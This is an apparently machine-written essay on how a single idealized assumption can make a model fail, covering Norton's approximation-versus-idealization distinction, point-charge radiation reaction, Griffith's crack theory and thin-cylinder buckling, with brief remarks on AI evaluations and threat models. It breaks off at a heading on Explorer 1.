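# When one idealized assumption makes a model fail: cases from physics, engineering, economics and machine learning, and the suspects in AI alignment

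## What a modelling primitive is and how an idealization can fail

A model stands in for some part of the world, called its target, and people use it to explain the target or predict its behaviour. Standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* include the billiard-ball model of a gas, the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and their prey, and a scale model of a bridge. A metro map is also a model, which passengers use to work out where to change trains.

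Every model has primitives, a few basic kinds of thing or relation that the modeller takes as given and does not explain. The metro map's primitives are the station, which the designer draws as a dot, and the connection, a line between two dots. Because a dot has no interior, a passenger cannot learn from the map that changing trains at a large station means walking through corridors for eight minutes. No correction to the map will help as long as stations remain dots.

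The designer knows that stations have a size. An idealization is a deliberate falsehood of this kind about the target. Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, calls idealizations strategic falsehoods. The modeller knows that they are false, so they are not errors, and does not mean to deceive anyone, so they are not lies. They also tend to describe a perfect case, with some quantity set to zero or infinity, such as no friction, no transaction costs or an endless population. Ladyman, in *Idealization*, gives the example of someone who works out how many tiles a floor needs by treating every tile as an exact square, although every real tile is slightly distorted.

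Science depends on idealizations, and most do little harm, but a few have ruined the models that relied on them. In some of those cases, physicists, engineers or economists identified the faulty assumption and replaced it. Their experience is useful to researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety, who also have to make assumptions about what an AI system is and what a test of it measures.

### Approximation and idealization

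Scientists often use "approximation" and "idealization" interchangeably. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes them by whether they introduce a second system. An approximation is an inexact description of the target itself, such as the statement that the pendulum on the wall takes roughly two seconds to swing. An idealization is another system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties describe the target inexactly. A pendulum with a weightless string and a bob of no size is an idealization of the one on the wall.

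Norton's worked example is a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a thin medium, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k a small friction coefficient. Its speed v obeys dv/dt = g − kv, which gives

v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

Early in the fall, the first term, v = gt, is nearly right. It is an approximation when used to describe this body in this medium. If the physicist instead considers the same body falling in a vacuum, she introduces a second, fictional body for which v = gt is exactly true, and that body is an idealization. The approximation and the idealization give the same velocity and the same error. With g at 9.8 metres per second squared and k at 0.1 per second, v = gt is about 5% too high after one second and 58% too high after ten.

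The difference matters when someone relies on the second system's other properties. Norton notes that a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block if the question is how blocks stack, but not if it is how they float. Sometimes there is no second system. Biologists describe a growing colony of bacteria with an exponential curve, which is slightly wrong because bacteria come in whole numbers. The fractional error shrinks as the colony grows, but even an infinite colony would not fit the curve perfectly, because the equation would reduce to "infinity = infinity". The curve is therefore an excellent approximation with no corresponding idealization.

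In other cases the second system exists but has the wrong properties. When a ball of radius 1 is stretched into an ever longer capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends), the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 2, which is also the ratio for an infinitely long cylinder. If the same ball is instead stretched evenly along one axis into an ever longer ellipsoid, it also becomes the infinite cylinder in the limit, but its ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. Using the cylinder to approximate a very long ellipsoid would therefore give a ratio about 15% too low, and making the ellipsoid even longer would not remove the error.

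Mathematicians and physicists call a limit singular when setting a small quantity to zero gives a different answer from letting it shrink towards zero. *Singular Limits* (Berry, 2002) illustrates this with a maggot in an apple. Finding half a maggot is worse than finding a whole one, and finding a third is worse still, because the eater has swallowed the rest, but finding no maggot is no cause for alarm. Berry adds that limits in physics are usually singular, so a modeller who sets a quantity to exactly zero or infinity has reason to check whether the limit is singular.

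### Two reasons to idealize

The philosopher Michael Weisberg sorts idealizations by the modeller's reason for making them. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019) describe and then criticize this distinction in *Deidealization*. In Galilean idealization, the modeller distorts the target to make the problem tractable, meaning solvable with the available mathematics and computers, and expects to put the details back later. For example, an astronomer might calculate the planets' orbits as if the sun were at rest, even though its motion affects them. In minimalist idealization, the modeller keeps only the core causes of the phenomenon and intends to leave the other details out, because they would not improve the explanation. The metro map is closer to this second case, because true distances and bends would only make it harder to read. In *Idealization*, Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014) count the use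 of multiple models as a third type and argue that each type needs its own justification.

A modeller who makes a Galilean idealization plans to restore the omitted factors later, but Knuuttila and Morgan doubt that this is always possible. The factors may be too many to list, or may depend on one another, so that adding one back changes the parts of the model already there. A modeller who makes a minimalist idealization has no such plan and relies instead on the claim that the omitted details make no real difference, which can be wrong.

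Mäki argues that these are different uses of idealization, not different kinds, and that critics go wrong when they judge an assumption by a use it was never meant for. His example is an economist who sets a country's exports and imports to zero. She knows that the country trades, but she may mean that trade is too small to matter for her purpose, or that the model applies only to countries that trade very little. She may only want easier mathematics, or plan to add trade in a later version. Each of these claims could be true, unlike the assumption itself. An idealization therefore fails when the claim behind it is false, most often the claim that what the modeller left out is negligible for the purpose at hand. The falsity of the idealization alone doesn't count against it, because everyone knew from the start that it was false.

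How much checking such claims need is a matter of dispute. The philosopher Angela Potochnik argues that scientists put little effort into removing their idealizations or even controlling their influence. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, reply that this is true only of an impossibly strict kind of check, a comparison with a complete description of the target, which nobody ever has. What physicists often do is compare the idealized model with one that is somewhat less idealized. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas (R is a constant), and treats the molecules as taking up no room and exerting no forces on each other. The van der Waals equation,

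(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT,

has one number, a, for the forces and another, b, for the room. Set both to zero and the ideal gas law comes back. The comparison shows where the simpler law is safe, namely at low pressure and high temperature. The van der Waals equation is itself idealized, since it treats molecules as hard spheres, but for this purpose it only has to be the more realistic of the two. Luo and Chua concede that the method is not always available. Sometimes the assumptions are too entangled to vary one at a time, and sometimes the limit is singular.

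### A wrong parameter and a wrong primitive

A parameter is a number in a model that the modeller can adjust, such as the slope of a line. Adjusting it is the natural response to a bad prediction, and often the right one, but sometimes it cannot work. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) describes an example in which a machine turns effort x into work y. The modeller assumes that each unit of effort yields the same amount of work, so that y = βx, and tries to find β. In reality, the machine loses a growing share of the effort to friction and follows y = 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). The true value of β, the machine's efficiency at very low effort, is 0.65.

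Suppose there were no friction and the modeller had guessed β = 0.5. Her only mistake would be a wrong parameter, so her errors would grow in proportion to x and would all vanish once she changed the slope to 0.65. For the case with friction, the table shows the true work minus the work that the line gives, for three slopes.

| Slope | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | +0.119 | +0.182 | +0.196 | +0.167 |
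| 0.565 | +0.054 | +0.052 | +0.001 | −0.093 |
| 0.650 | −0.031 | −0.118 | −0.254 | −0.433 |

Every row has a pattern, and no other slope would do better, because the real machine's work per unit of effort falls steadily from 0.65 near zero to 0.54 at x = 4, while a straight line through the origin keeps it constant. Letting the line start above or below zero would not remove the error either. The real curve bends downwards, so the best line lies above it at both ends and below it in the middle. An error that no choice of parameters can remove is called a structural error.

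Analysts look for such patterns by plotting the leftover errors, or residuals. NIST's *How can I assess the sufficiency of the functional part of the model?*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, recommends plotting them against every available variable, including ones outside the model, such as room temperature or the day of the measurement. Its example of a bad fit is a quadratic curve for readings from a thermocouple, an electrical thermometer. The residuals form waves and span a range about fifty times as wide as the residuals from a more flexible fit, even though a quadratic looks like a reasonable first choice.

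Noise in real measurements can hide a gentle curve. In O'Hagan's example, a modeller who does not notice the curve estimates a slope of 0.562, give or take 0.029, from 11 readings spread over efforts between x = 0.1 and x = 4. With 91 readings, she estimates 0.571, give or take 0.012. The true value, 0.65, is about three margins of error away in the first case and more than six in the second, so the extra data mainly makes her more confident in a wrong number. Even with unlimited data, the best slope depends on the range she measures: it is 0.605 for efforts between 0.1 and 2, 0.565 between 0.1 and 4, and 0.529 between 2 and 6. When a supposed constant changes with the range of measurements like this, the primitive may be wrong.

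The model's error is worst outside the range of the data. At x = 20, the line with slope 0.565 predicts 11.3 units of work, but the real machine delivers 6.5. Modellers commonly respond with a correction factor, a number they fit to past results and apply to the model's output while leaving the primitive unchanged. O'Hagan tried a more flexible version, an extra error term that can vary with x. His predictions became good within the range of the data and improved with more readings, but neither happened outside it. Any slope can be paired with an error term that makes the total match the data perfectly, so nobody can tell from the readings alone which pair is right. He suggested adding knowledge about the missing friction, for instance that the shortfall is zero at zero effort and grows from there.

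### Samples, tests and threat models

A common primitive in statistics is the assumption that data points are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that each one comes from the same unchanging distribution and is unaffected by the others. Throws of a single die come very close to this. Midday temperatures are not independent, because Tuesday's tends to resemble Monday's, and July's come from a different distribution than January's.

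Evaluations often rely on this primitive. An evaluation is a test of a trained AI system whose result people use to predict how the system will behave in use. A driving test is similar. The examiner watches for forty minutes in daylight, and the licensing authority infers how the candidate will drive for years. It assumes that the route is a fair sample of the roads the candidate will meet, and that the candidate will drive the same way without an examiner in the car.

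In AI safety, a threat model is a description of how an AI system could cause serious harm, including what kind of thing the system is. Someone who buys a heavier lock for their front door also has a threat model, in which the burglar is a stranger without a key. The weight of the lock is a parameter of that model. If the thief is actually a lodger who has a key, no increase in the lock's weight will prevent the theft.

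### Ways of failing

The historical cases show several ways for an idealization to fail.

- An infinity appears. The modeller shrinks something to nothing, and a quantity that depends on its size grows without limit, as the energy of an electric charge does when the charge has no size.
- A small omitted effect decides the outcome. The effect may be tiny almost everywhere and still settle the result from one thin region or one brief moment. Singular limits often do their harm in this way.
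- Hidden dependence fattens the tail, meaning that extreme outcomes become far more likely than the modeller calculated. If each of a hundred houses has a 1% chance of flooding in a year, independently of the others, the chance that ten or more flood is about 1 in 13 million. If they all stand on one flood plain and flood together, it is 1 in 100.
- The data change. The modeller fits or tests the model under one set of conditions and uses it under another, a difference that statisticians call distribution shift.
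- The system reacts. A navigation app finds an empty side street and sends every driver down it, and the street is no longer empty.
- The chooser is not as assumed. The model contains someone who decides, and real people do not decide in that way.

These failures can overlap, since a system that reacts to a model also changes the data, and it is often hard to trace a failure to a single assumption. They also differ in how much warning they give. An infinity can appear in the calculations before anyone has measured anything. The curve in O'Hagan's machine shows up in the residuals once there are enough readings. But if conditions change only after testing, or people react only once the model is in use, the past residuals may show no pattern.

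## Objects without size: point charges and perfectly sharp cracks

In electromagnetism, physicists usually treat a charged particle as a point. This works when they specify the surrounding field and calculate how the charge moves, or specify the motion and calculate the field it produces. It fails when they try to calculate both at once, because the charge's own field then acts on it, and that field is infinite at the location of a point charge. Gralla, Harte and Wald (2009) conclude in *A Rigorous Derivation of Electromagnetic Self-force* that the combined equations "simply do not make mathematical sense".

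### The energy of a point charge

One way to study this infinity is to give the charge a radius R and then shrink it. Baez (2015), in *Struggles With the Continuum*, goes through a calculation that the physicist Max Abraham made in 1902, treating the electron as a small sphere with its charge e spread evenly over the surface. At a distance r from the centre, anywhere outside the sphere, the electric field is

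E = e/(4πε₀r²),

where ε₀ is a constant, the permittivity of free space. Inside the sphere the field is zero. An electric field stores an energy of ε₀E²/2 per unit of volume. A thin shell of radius r and thickness dr has a volume of 4πr²dr, so it holds an energy of e²/(8πε₀r²) dr. Adding up the shells from the surface of the sphere outwards gives the total:

U = ∫ e²/(8πε₀r²) dr (from R to infinity) = e²/(8πε₀R).

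Halving the radius doubles the energy, and as R approaches zero the energy grows without limit.

Energy has mass, so the field contributes to the particle's mass. For an electron, the field energy equals the whole rest energy (8.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules) when the radius R is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, which Baez notes is roughly the radius of a proton. Physicists know that electrons are not spheres of that size. If an electron had a thousandth of that radius, its field alone would have the mass of a thousand electrons, and the rest of it would need a mass of minus 999 electrons for the total to match the measured value.

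Physicists have done this by letting the particle's "bare" mass go to minus infinity as its radius goes to zero, so that the total mass stays at the measured value. They call the procedure mass renormalization. Like a correction factor, it sets one number to match a measurement, and it still treats the particle as a point. Gralla and colleagues see no justification for a material mass that is negative or infinite. Steane (2014), in *Reduced-order Abraham-Lorentz-Dirac equation and the consistency of classical electromagnetism*, argues that a point with finite charge and finite inertia is impossible in classical physics, and that the theory is consistent once physicists rule such objects out.

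A model that gives the electron a size must also include a material to hold the charge together. In 1904 Hendrik Lorentz calculated the momentum of the field around a moving charged sphere. The mass that follows from this momentum is 4/3 of the mass that follows from the field energy, although the two should agree. Henri Poincaré found the reason in 1906. Like charges repel, so the sphere would explode without a material holding it together, and the calculation had left out that material's energy.

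### Runaway solutions and pre-acceleration

An accelerating charge emits radiation, which carries energy away. The charge has to supply that energy, so a force must act on it, and physicists call this force radiation reaction. For a charge of mass m that moves much more slowly than light, the radiated power is mτa², where a is the acceleration and

τ = e²/(6πε₀mc³),

with c the speed of light. For an electron, τ is about 6.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, in which light travels about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres.

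The lecture notes *Abraham–Lorentz Radiation Reaction Force* derive the force from this power. If the motion repeats itself, as in an oscillation, integration by parts shows that the total of a² over a full cycle equals minus the total of (da/dt)v, where v is the velocity. A force of mτ(da/dt) therefore removes exactly the energy that the charge radiates. Adding it to Newton's second law gives the Abraham–Lorentz equation:

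ma = F + mτ(da/dt),

where F is the force from outside. In ordinary mechanics, the position and velocity of a particle at one moment determine its later motion. Here the physicist also has to specify its acceleration.

Now suppose that no outside force acts. With F = 0 the equation reduces to a = τ(da/dt), and its solution is

a(t) = a₀e^(t/τ),

where a₀ is the acceleration at time zero. If a₀ is exactly zero, the charge coasts along at a steady speed, as it should. With any other starting value, the acceleration grows by a factor of 2.7 every 6.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. An electron that started with an acceleration of one metre per second squared would pass the speed of light in less than 5 × 10⁻²² seconds. In the relativistic version of the equation, which Paul Dirac derived in 1938, it would only approach the speed of light, but it would still accelerate for ever with nothing pushing it.

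Nobody has ever observed such a runaway solution, but Bild, Deckert and Ruhl note in *Radiation reaction in classical electrodynamics* (2019) that almost all solutions of Dirac's equation are unstable. The equation also gives strange results for charges that attract each other. Baez recounts a result that C. Jayaratnam Eliezer found in 1943 for two opposite charges moving symmetrically towards each other. They should collide, but according to the equation they turn round and fly apart at ever-increasing speed. Physicists wanted several proofs before they believed this.

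The extra term matters even though τ is so small, because this is a singular limit of the kind that Berry describes. A charge with no force on it does not accelerate if τ is exactly zero, but the runaway exists for any positive τ and gets faster as τ shrinks.

Dirac dealt with the runaways by adding a rule, which was to discard every solution in which the acceleration goes on growing after the forces have stopped. The rule leaves one solution:

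a(t) = (1/mτ) ∫ F(s)e^(−(s−t)/τ) ds (from s = t to infinity).

The acceleration at time t is then a weighted average of F/m at all later times, with most of the weight on the next few multiples of τ. To prevent a later runaway, the charge must have exactly the right acceleration at t, which depends on forces that have not yet acted.

If a constant force F switches on at time zero, the acceleration afterwards is F/m, as usual. Before time zero there is no force, so the equation allows only an acceleration that grows as e^(t/τ). The acceleration cannot jump at time zero, because da/dt would then be infinite. It must therefore reach F/m at time zero, so before then it is (F/m)e^(t/τ). At a time τ before the force switches on, the charge already has 37% of its full acceleration.

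Physicists call this pre-acceleration. A slide from a University of Rochester course, *Today in Physics 218* (2004), describes it as "almost as bad as a runaway". Even if 10⁻²³ seconds is too short for anyone to notice, Gralla and colleagues object on principle, because the rule makes effects precede their causes in a theory that otherwise never allows it. Baez shows that deleting the term responsible from the relativistic equation doesn't work either, because what remains allows no acceleration at all.

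### Shrinking the charge and the mass together

If a physicist shrinks a charged body while holding its charge and mass fixed, the infinite energy comes back. If she keeps the body at a finite size, its motion depends on what it is made of and how it moves internally, so there is no general law of motion. Gralla and colleagues avoided both problems by starting with an extended body made of ordinary matter and shrinking its size, charge and mass together in the same proportion.

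The energy in a charged body's field is proportional to the charge squared divided by the radius. Suppose the field accounts for a tenth of the body's mass, and the radius shrinks to a hundredth of its original size. If the charge and mass stay fixed, the field energy rises a hundredfold, equivalent to ten times the body's total mass, which is impossible unless the material has negative mass. If the charge and mass also fall to a hundredth, the field energy falls to (1/100)² ÷ (1/100), or a hundredth. The field's share of the mass therefore stays at a tenth however small the body becomes, as long as the charge and mass shrink in proportion to the radius.

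In the limit, the body vanishes and leaves only a path. The ratio of charge to mass stays constant, so outside fields bend this path just as they would bend the original body's. Gralla and colleagues proved that the path obeys the ordinary force law, with no self-force. To the next order of accuracy, the body's field looks like that of a point charge moving along the path. The point charge is now a lowest-order description of something small, which makes it an approximation in Norton's sense, and the theory no longer has to contain an object with no size.

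Radiation reaction is then the first correction to the body's motion. The time τ is proportional to the charge squared divided by the mass, so it shrinks along with the body. For a body with negligible spin and no lopsidedness in its charge, the correction is the familiar mτ(da/dt), except that a is the acceleration already calculated for the uncorrected path. When no outside force acts, that acceleration and its rate of change are both zero, so the correction is zero and there is no runaway.

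Small corrections add up, however, and after a long time the real path will be far from the uncorrected one. Physicists would therefore like a single equation that stays accurate throughout. If they replace the known acceleration in the correction with the unknown one that they are solving for, they get the Abraham–Lorentz equation again. This gives the charge a freedom that it did not have before, since its starting acceleration can now take any value, and the runaways come from that freedom. The alternative is to put F/m in place of a in the correction, which gives

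ma = F + τ(dF/dt).

Physicists call this the reduced-order equation, and its relativistic version is the Landau–Lifshitz equation. Position and velocity are again enough to determine the motion. The reduced-order equation differs from the original only by terms of order τ², which are beyond the accuracy of the derivation. The original equation goes wrong because it treats a first-order result as exact.

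Gralla and colleagues rigorously proved the first-order correction. They argue, without a full proof, that the reduced-order equation remains accurate over long times. They find no comparable justification for the original equation.

The two equations give nearly the same motion for the constant force from before. In the reduced-order equation, the charge stays still until time zero, when dF/dt is infinite and the velocity jumps by Fτ/m. The charge gains the same velocity through pre-acceleration in the other equation, so from then on the two velocities are equal and the positions differ by Fτ²/m.

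Baylis and Huschilt (2002), in *Problematic solutions to the Landau-Lifshitz equation*, consider the jump a serious defect because it implies infinite radiation when a charge enters an electric field with a perfectly sharp edge, a problem Dirac's equation does not have. But a perfectly sharp edge is an idealization, and the reduced-order equation is meant for forces that change gradually. Nakhleh (2012), in *The Lorentz-Dirac and Landau-Lifshitz equations from the perspective of modern renormalization theory*, limits its validity to motions that change over distances much larger than the classical electron radius, 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres. A perfectly sharp edge falls outside that range, so the objection seems to show where the equation stops being valid more than a fault within its range.

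Some physicists still treat a charge as a true point. Hnizdo and Vaman (2019), in *Electromagnetic self-force of a point charge from the rate of change*, calculated the self-force on a point charge moving in a straight line without removing any infinities by hand, and arrived at Dirac's equation. If they are right, a more careful treatment of the point leads to the same equation, so the runaways did not come from sloppy mathematics. They also say there are good reasons to regard a point charge as unphysical in classical theory.

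A different proposal does keep the particle a point, but only by changing the rules for the field around it. In Baez's account, Jerzy Kijowski restricts how the field may behave close to the particle and leaves the singular part of the field out of the energy. In 1998 Kijowski, Gittel and Zeidler proved that the future is then determined, at least for a short time.

Yaghjian (2025), in *Conservation of Momentum and Energy in the Lorentz-Abraham-Dirac Equation of Motion*, models the charge as a sphere instead of a point and traces the pre-acceleration to the usual formula for the self-force. That formula is a series that breaks down just after an abrupt change in the outside force, for about as long as light takes to cross the sphere. When Yaghjian adds separate forces for those brief intervals, the pre-acceleration disappears. However, he assumes the sphere is rigid, which is awkward in relativity,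 as the next section explains.

### Collisions between electrons and laser light

Radiation reaction is usually too weak to notice, so physicists need extremely strong fields to test these equations. In *Observation of quantum effects on radiation reaction in strong fields*, Los, Gerstmayr and colleagues (2026) fired electrons with an average energy of 609 million electronvolts (MeV) head-on into a tightly focused laser pulse. They could not measure the electrons' energies before they hit the pulse, so they compared 687 successful collisions with 608 shots without a collision.

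The beams that collided had less energy on average, and the peak at the high end of their energy spectrum was lower. The difference in the peak exceeded five standard deviations (5σ), the usual threshold in particle physics for claiming an observation. If collisions had no effect, a gap that large would appear about once in 190 million experiments. Electrons also lost more energy in the shots that produced more gamma rays, as expected if radiation slowed them. Earlier experiments of this type had fewer than ten successful collisions and never exceeded 3σ.

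The 5σ figure is for the existence of radiation reaction. The evidence on which equation describes it best comes from only ten shots, because fitting one model to one shot took about 19,200 hours of processor time, as Los, Gerstmayr and colleagues (2024) explain in the preprint of the same paper. They fitted the classical Landau–Lifshitz equation and two quantum models. In one quantum model the electron emits light as a smooth stream, and in the other it emits single photons at random moments. Each shot alone gave weak evidence for the quantum models over the classical one. Together the ten shots gave strong evidence, but they could not show which of the two quantum models was better.

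The repaired equation, Landau–Lifshitz, did worse than the quantum models because it keeps another classical assumption, that a charge can emit light of any frequency. In quantum theory, an electron cannot emit a photon with more energy than the electron itself has, so the quantum models predict smaller energy losses and fit better. The poorer fit does not count against the repair, because Gralla and colleagues had said that their result applies to electrons only as far as a classical description does. Nor does the experiment measure the size of the electron, which does not appear in the Landau–Lifshitz equation.

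The spread of the electrons' energies could distinguish the two quantum models. *Radiation reaction measurements via single-shot energy-loss determination in high-intensity laser-electron collisions* (2026), a proposal for more precise tests, explains that classical radiation reaction narrows the spread, while random emission widens it. For one of their shots, Los and colleagues estimated that a peak 32 MeV wide would shrink to 19 MeV in the classical model, change little with smooth quantum emission, to about 34 MeV, and widen to 58 MeV with random emission. Although these differences look large enough to measure, electrons in the same beam are also exposed to different laser intensities, which widens the spread too, and nobody measured the intensities shot by shot.

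Nobody has yet precisely tested the classical equation under the conditions where it should work. *Towards precision quantitative measurement of radiation reaction within the classical radiation-dominated regime* (2026) proposes such a test with lower-energy electrons, of some tens of MeV, for which radiation reaction would dominate the motion while quantum effects stayed modest. Predicting an experiment's spectra is even harder than fitting them. Rogers (2026), in *Macroscopic Classical and Quantum Models of Inverse Compton Scattering*, writes that no existing model had successfully predicted the spectra of a real experiment in which radiation reaction matters. Los and colleagues had to infer the effective laser intensity and where the collision happened from the same spectra they used to compare the models.

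### Perfectly sharp cracks

Engineers met a similar infinity in the study of fracture. In 1913 Charles Inglis calculated the stress, or force per unit of area, around an elliptical hole in a plate that someone pulls from both sides, at right angles to the hole's long axis. If σ is the stress far from the hole, the stress at each tip is

σ(1 + 2√(a/ρ)),

where a now stands for half the length of the hole and ρ for the radius of curvature at the tip. For a round hole the two are equal, and the stress triples. A narrow slot 2 millimetres long with a tip radius of a hundredth of a millimetre multiplies it by 21.

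A crack is a slot whose tip radius is close to zero. If an engineer idealizes it as perfectly sharp, the calculated stress at the tip is infinite under any load. If the engineer also makes the natural assumption that a material breaks wherever the stress exceeds its strength, a pane of glass with one sharp crack should fall apart under its own weight, but real panes survive for years with cracks in them. The engineer could give the tip a radius about the size of an atom, but the predicted strength would then depend on a length that is very hard to measure, at a scale where glass is no longer the smooth material the formula assumes.

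In 1921, Alan Griffith, who worked on aircraft materials, replaced the stress criterion with an energy balance. When a crack grows, the stretched material on either side of it relaxes and releases energy, but creating new surface takes energy. Griffith proposed that a crack grows only if this releases at least as much energy as the new surface requires.

For a thin plate, the energy released per unit of thickness by a crack of half-length a is πσ²a²/E, where E is now the stiffness of the material (Young's modulus). The crack has two faces, each of length 2a, so their surface energy is 4aγ per unit of thickness, where γ is the energy per unit of area. If the crack grows slightly at both ends, the release rises at a rate of 2πσ²a/E and the cost at a rate of 4γ. Setting the two equal gives the breaking stress:

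σ = √(2Eγ/(πa)).

Round figures for glass are a stiffness of 70 billion pascals and a surface energy of 1 joule per square metre. A plate with a crack 2 millimetres long (a = 0.001 metres) then breaks at

√(2 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1 ÷ (π × 0.001)) ≈ 6.7 million pascals.

With a crack a thousand times shorter, the plate breaks at about 210 million pascals. Under a steady stress of 5 million pascals, it can tolerate any crack up to about 3.6 millimetres long. Inglis's formula gives an infinite stress at the tip of every one of these cracks if they are perfectly sharp, so it can't be used to distinguish a safe plate from a dangerous one.

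Griffith's crack is still perfectly sharp, and the stress at its tip is still infinite, but his method works because the energy is finite. As the distance r from the tip shrinks, the stress grows as 1/√r and the stored energy per unit volume grows as 1/r. The ring of material at distance r shrinks in proportion to r, so the total energy stays finite. Around a point charge, the energy per unit volume grows as 1/r⁴ while the volume of a thin shell shrinks only as r², so the total is infinite and an energy balance could not have fixed the point-charge model. The faulty assumption in the crack model was that a material fails when the stress at a single point gets too high, and engineers could drop it while keeping the sharp tip.

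Griffith's formula suits glass and other brittle materials. In a metal, the material near the crack's tip flows before it breaks, and this flow can absorb thousands of times more energy than creating the new surface does. George Irwin and Egon Orowan later added the energy of the flow to the surface energy in Griffith's formula, and engineers now measure the total for each metal.

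## Perfect shapes, rigid bodies and fluids without friction

A physicist whose calculation gives an infinite energy or stress can see that something is wrong with the model. Engineers who treated a cylinder as perfectly round, or a satellite as perfectly rigid, had no such warning, because their answers were finite and believable. The answers were wrong because an effect that looked negligible decided the outcome. Mathematicians who left friction out of the theory of fluids also got a finite answer, but it was plainly absurd.

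### Buckling of thin cylinders

An empty drinks can will hold an adult who steps onto it carefully, but it collapses if someone taps its side. The wall buckles, meaning it suddenly folds into a different shape even though the metal is strong enough to bear the stress. Rockets contain much larger thin-walled cylinders, and their designers need to know how much load each can carry before it buckles.

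For a perfect metal cylinder of moderate length, the classical theory gives a buckling stress of

σ = 0.605Et/r,

where E is again the stiffness of the material, t is the thickness of the wall and r is the radius of the cylinder. Take an aluminium can with a radius of 33 millimetres, a wall 0.1 millimetres thick and a stiffness of 70 billion pascals. Its buckling stress is 0.605 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 0.1/33, or about 128 million pascals. The wall has a cross-section of about 21 square millimetres, so the can should hold 271 kilograms.

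Aircraft designers began to use thin load-bearing shells in the late 1920s, and experimenters soon found that real cylinders were much weaker than classical theory predicted. According to NASA's design guide *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020), some buckled at only 10% of the predicted load. Results also varied widely between supposedly identical cylinders, even when the same researcher tested them. To get loads they could design with, engineers multiplied the classical load by a correction factor, called a knockdown factor. From the mid-1930s to the late 1950s, most experimenters collected data for these factors rather than trying to find out why the theory failed.

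Theodore von Kármán and Hsue-shen Tsien found the first part of the explanation in 1941. A flat plate can usually carry more load after it buckles, but a cylinder abruptly loses much of its strength. Von Kármán and Tsien showed that a cylinder also has buckled equilibrium shapes at loads well below the classical one, so a small irregularity could tip it into one of them early. In 1950 Lloyd Donnell and C. C. Wan included irregularities in the calculation. As the load on an imperfect cylinder rises, its dents deepen, and the cylinder reaches a maximum load that can be far below the classical value. The larger the initial dents, the lower the maximum. If they are very large, the cylinder gives way gradually instead of buckling suddenly.

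The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter had meanwhile developed a general theory of buckling, published in 1945, which rigorously proved this extreme sensitivity. In *Buckling of circular cylindrical shells under axial compression*, Budiansky and Hutchinson describe his result for a cylinder with regular ripples, like the ribs around a food tin. Ripples as deep as the wall is thick reduce the buckling load to a fifth of the classical value, and deeper ones reduce it towards a tenth.

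In Koiter's theory, the strength lost to very shallow ripples is proportional to the square root of their depth. Ripples a hundredth as deep as the wall is thick, or a thousandth of a millimetre on the drinks can, reduce the strength by about 15%. To cut that loss to 1.5%, the manufacturer would have to make the ripples a hundred times shallower. The strength does return to the classical value as the ripples vanish, so the limit is not singular, but it returns so slowly that an ordinary cylinder never gets close.

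### The correction factor and the measured shape

For plain metal cylinders under compression, NASA recommends the factor

γ = 1 − 0.901(1 − e^(−φ)), with φ = (1/16)√(r/t).

The drinks can has a radius 330 times its wall thickness, so φ is 1.14 and γ is 0.39. A designer would therefore count on it to carry 105 kilograms instead of 271. For a cylinder with a radius 1,500 times its wall thickness, near the limit of the formula's range, γ falls to 0.18.

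The formula is a curve along the bottom of the results from about 200 compression tests, most of them between 1928 and 1960. It still starts from a perfect cylinder, and the size of the correction was a sign that the theory had left out something important. Budiansky and Hutchinson asked whether such factors have any physical basis or would keep falling as weaker cylinders turned up. They found that rippled cylinders that begin to buckle above roughly 30% of the classical load tend to collapse at once, while those that begin at lower loads buckle much more mildly and can sometimes carry more load. This gives the usual factors of a quarter to a third some physical basis, although lower collapse loads remain possible. In the tests, the factor also depends on r/t, which they could explain only by supposing that thinner shells tend to have larger imperfections.

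Designers have used the factors successfully on many spacecraft, including the Space Shuttle. But the factors add extra weight, because they come from tests of old cylinders that were cruder than modern ones. In high-precision tests, cylinders often reach 70% to 90% of the classical load. The factors are also hard to extend to new designs. For cylinders made of layered composites, the recommendation is based on tests of only twelve specimens.

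Engineers can instead measure the real shape and calculate with that. NASA reports that their predictions generally come within 5% of the test results when they also measure how the ends are held and how evenly the load presses on them. Hilburger's *High-Fidelity Buckling Analysis of Composite Cylinders using the STAGS Finite Element Code* describes tests of this method on three cylinders of graphite fibre and epoxy resin, with a radius of 20 centimetres and walls 1 millimetre thick. Researchers measured the inner and outer surfaces at points about 3 millimetres apart and put the measurements into a computer model. The cylinders buckled at loads 7.8%, 13.7% and 17.6% below the predictions for perfect versions of them. Their behaviour under load fell mostly within the range predicted by the models that included the imperfections.

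The agreement was not always within 5%. In one run for the third cylinder, the model buckled at 89% of the classical load and the real cylinder at 80%, so the prediction was 11% too high. The correction factor for a metal cylinder of the same proportions is 0.47, which would have been further off. The wall of this cylinder was out of place by up to one and a half times its own thickness, yet the cylinder lost only a fifth of its classical strength. Koiter's ripples weaken a cylinder far more at a smaller depth because their pattern matches the one in which it buckles. An engineer therefore has to know the shape of the dents as well as their depth.

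Designers cannot measure a cylinder's imperfections before it is built, but cylinders made by the same process tend to have the same pattern of imperfections, which engineers can include in the model in advance. For example, a large cylinder made by joining eight curved panels is usually slightly oval, with eight shallow waves around its circumference. For the Shuttle's solid rocket boosters, an analysis that included measured imperfections allowed a lighter structure and launches in stronger winds.

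Dents are the main reason for the gap between theory and tests, but other idealizations contribute. The classical theory assumes that a cylinder can expand freely as the load squeezes it, whereas real supports hold its ends in place and bend the wall nearby. This bending can lower the buckling load of unstiffened cylinders by 10% to 20%. In one set of calculations, uneven loading lowered it by another 3% to 5%, but by less than 1% once the model also included the measured dents.

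### The spin of Explorer 1

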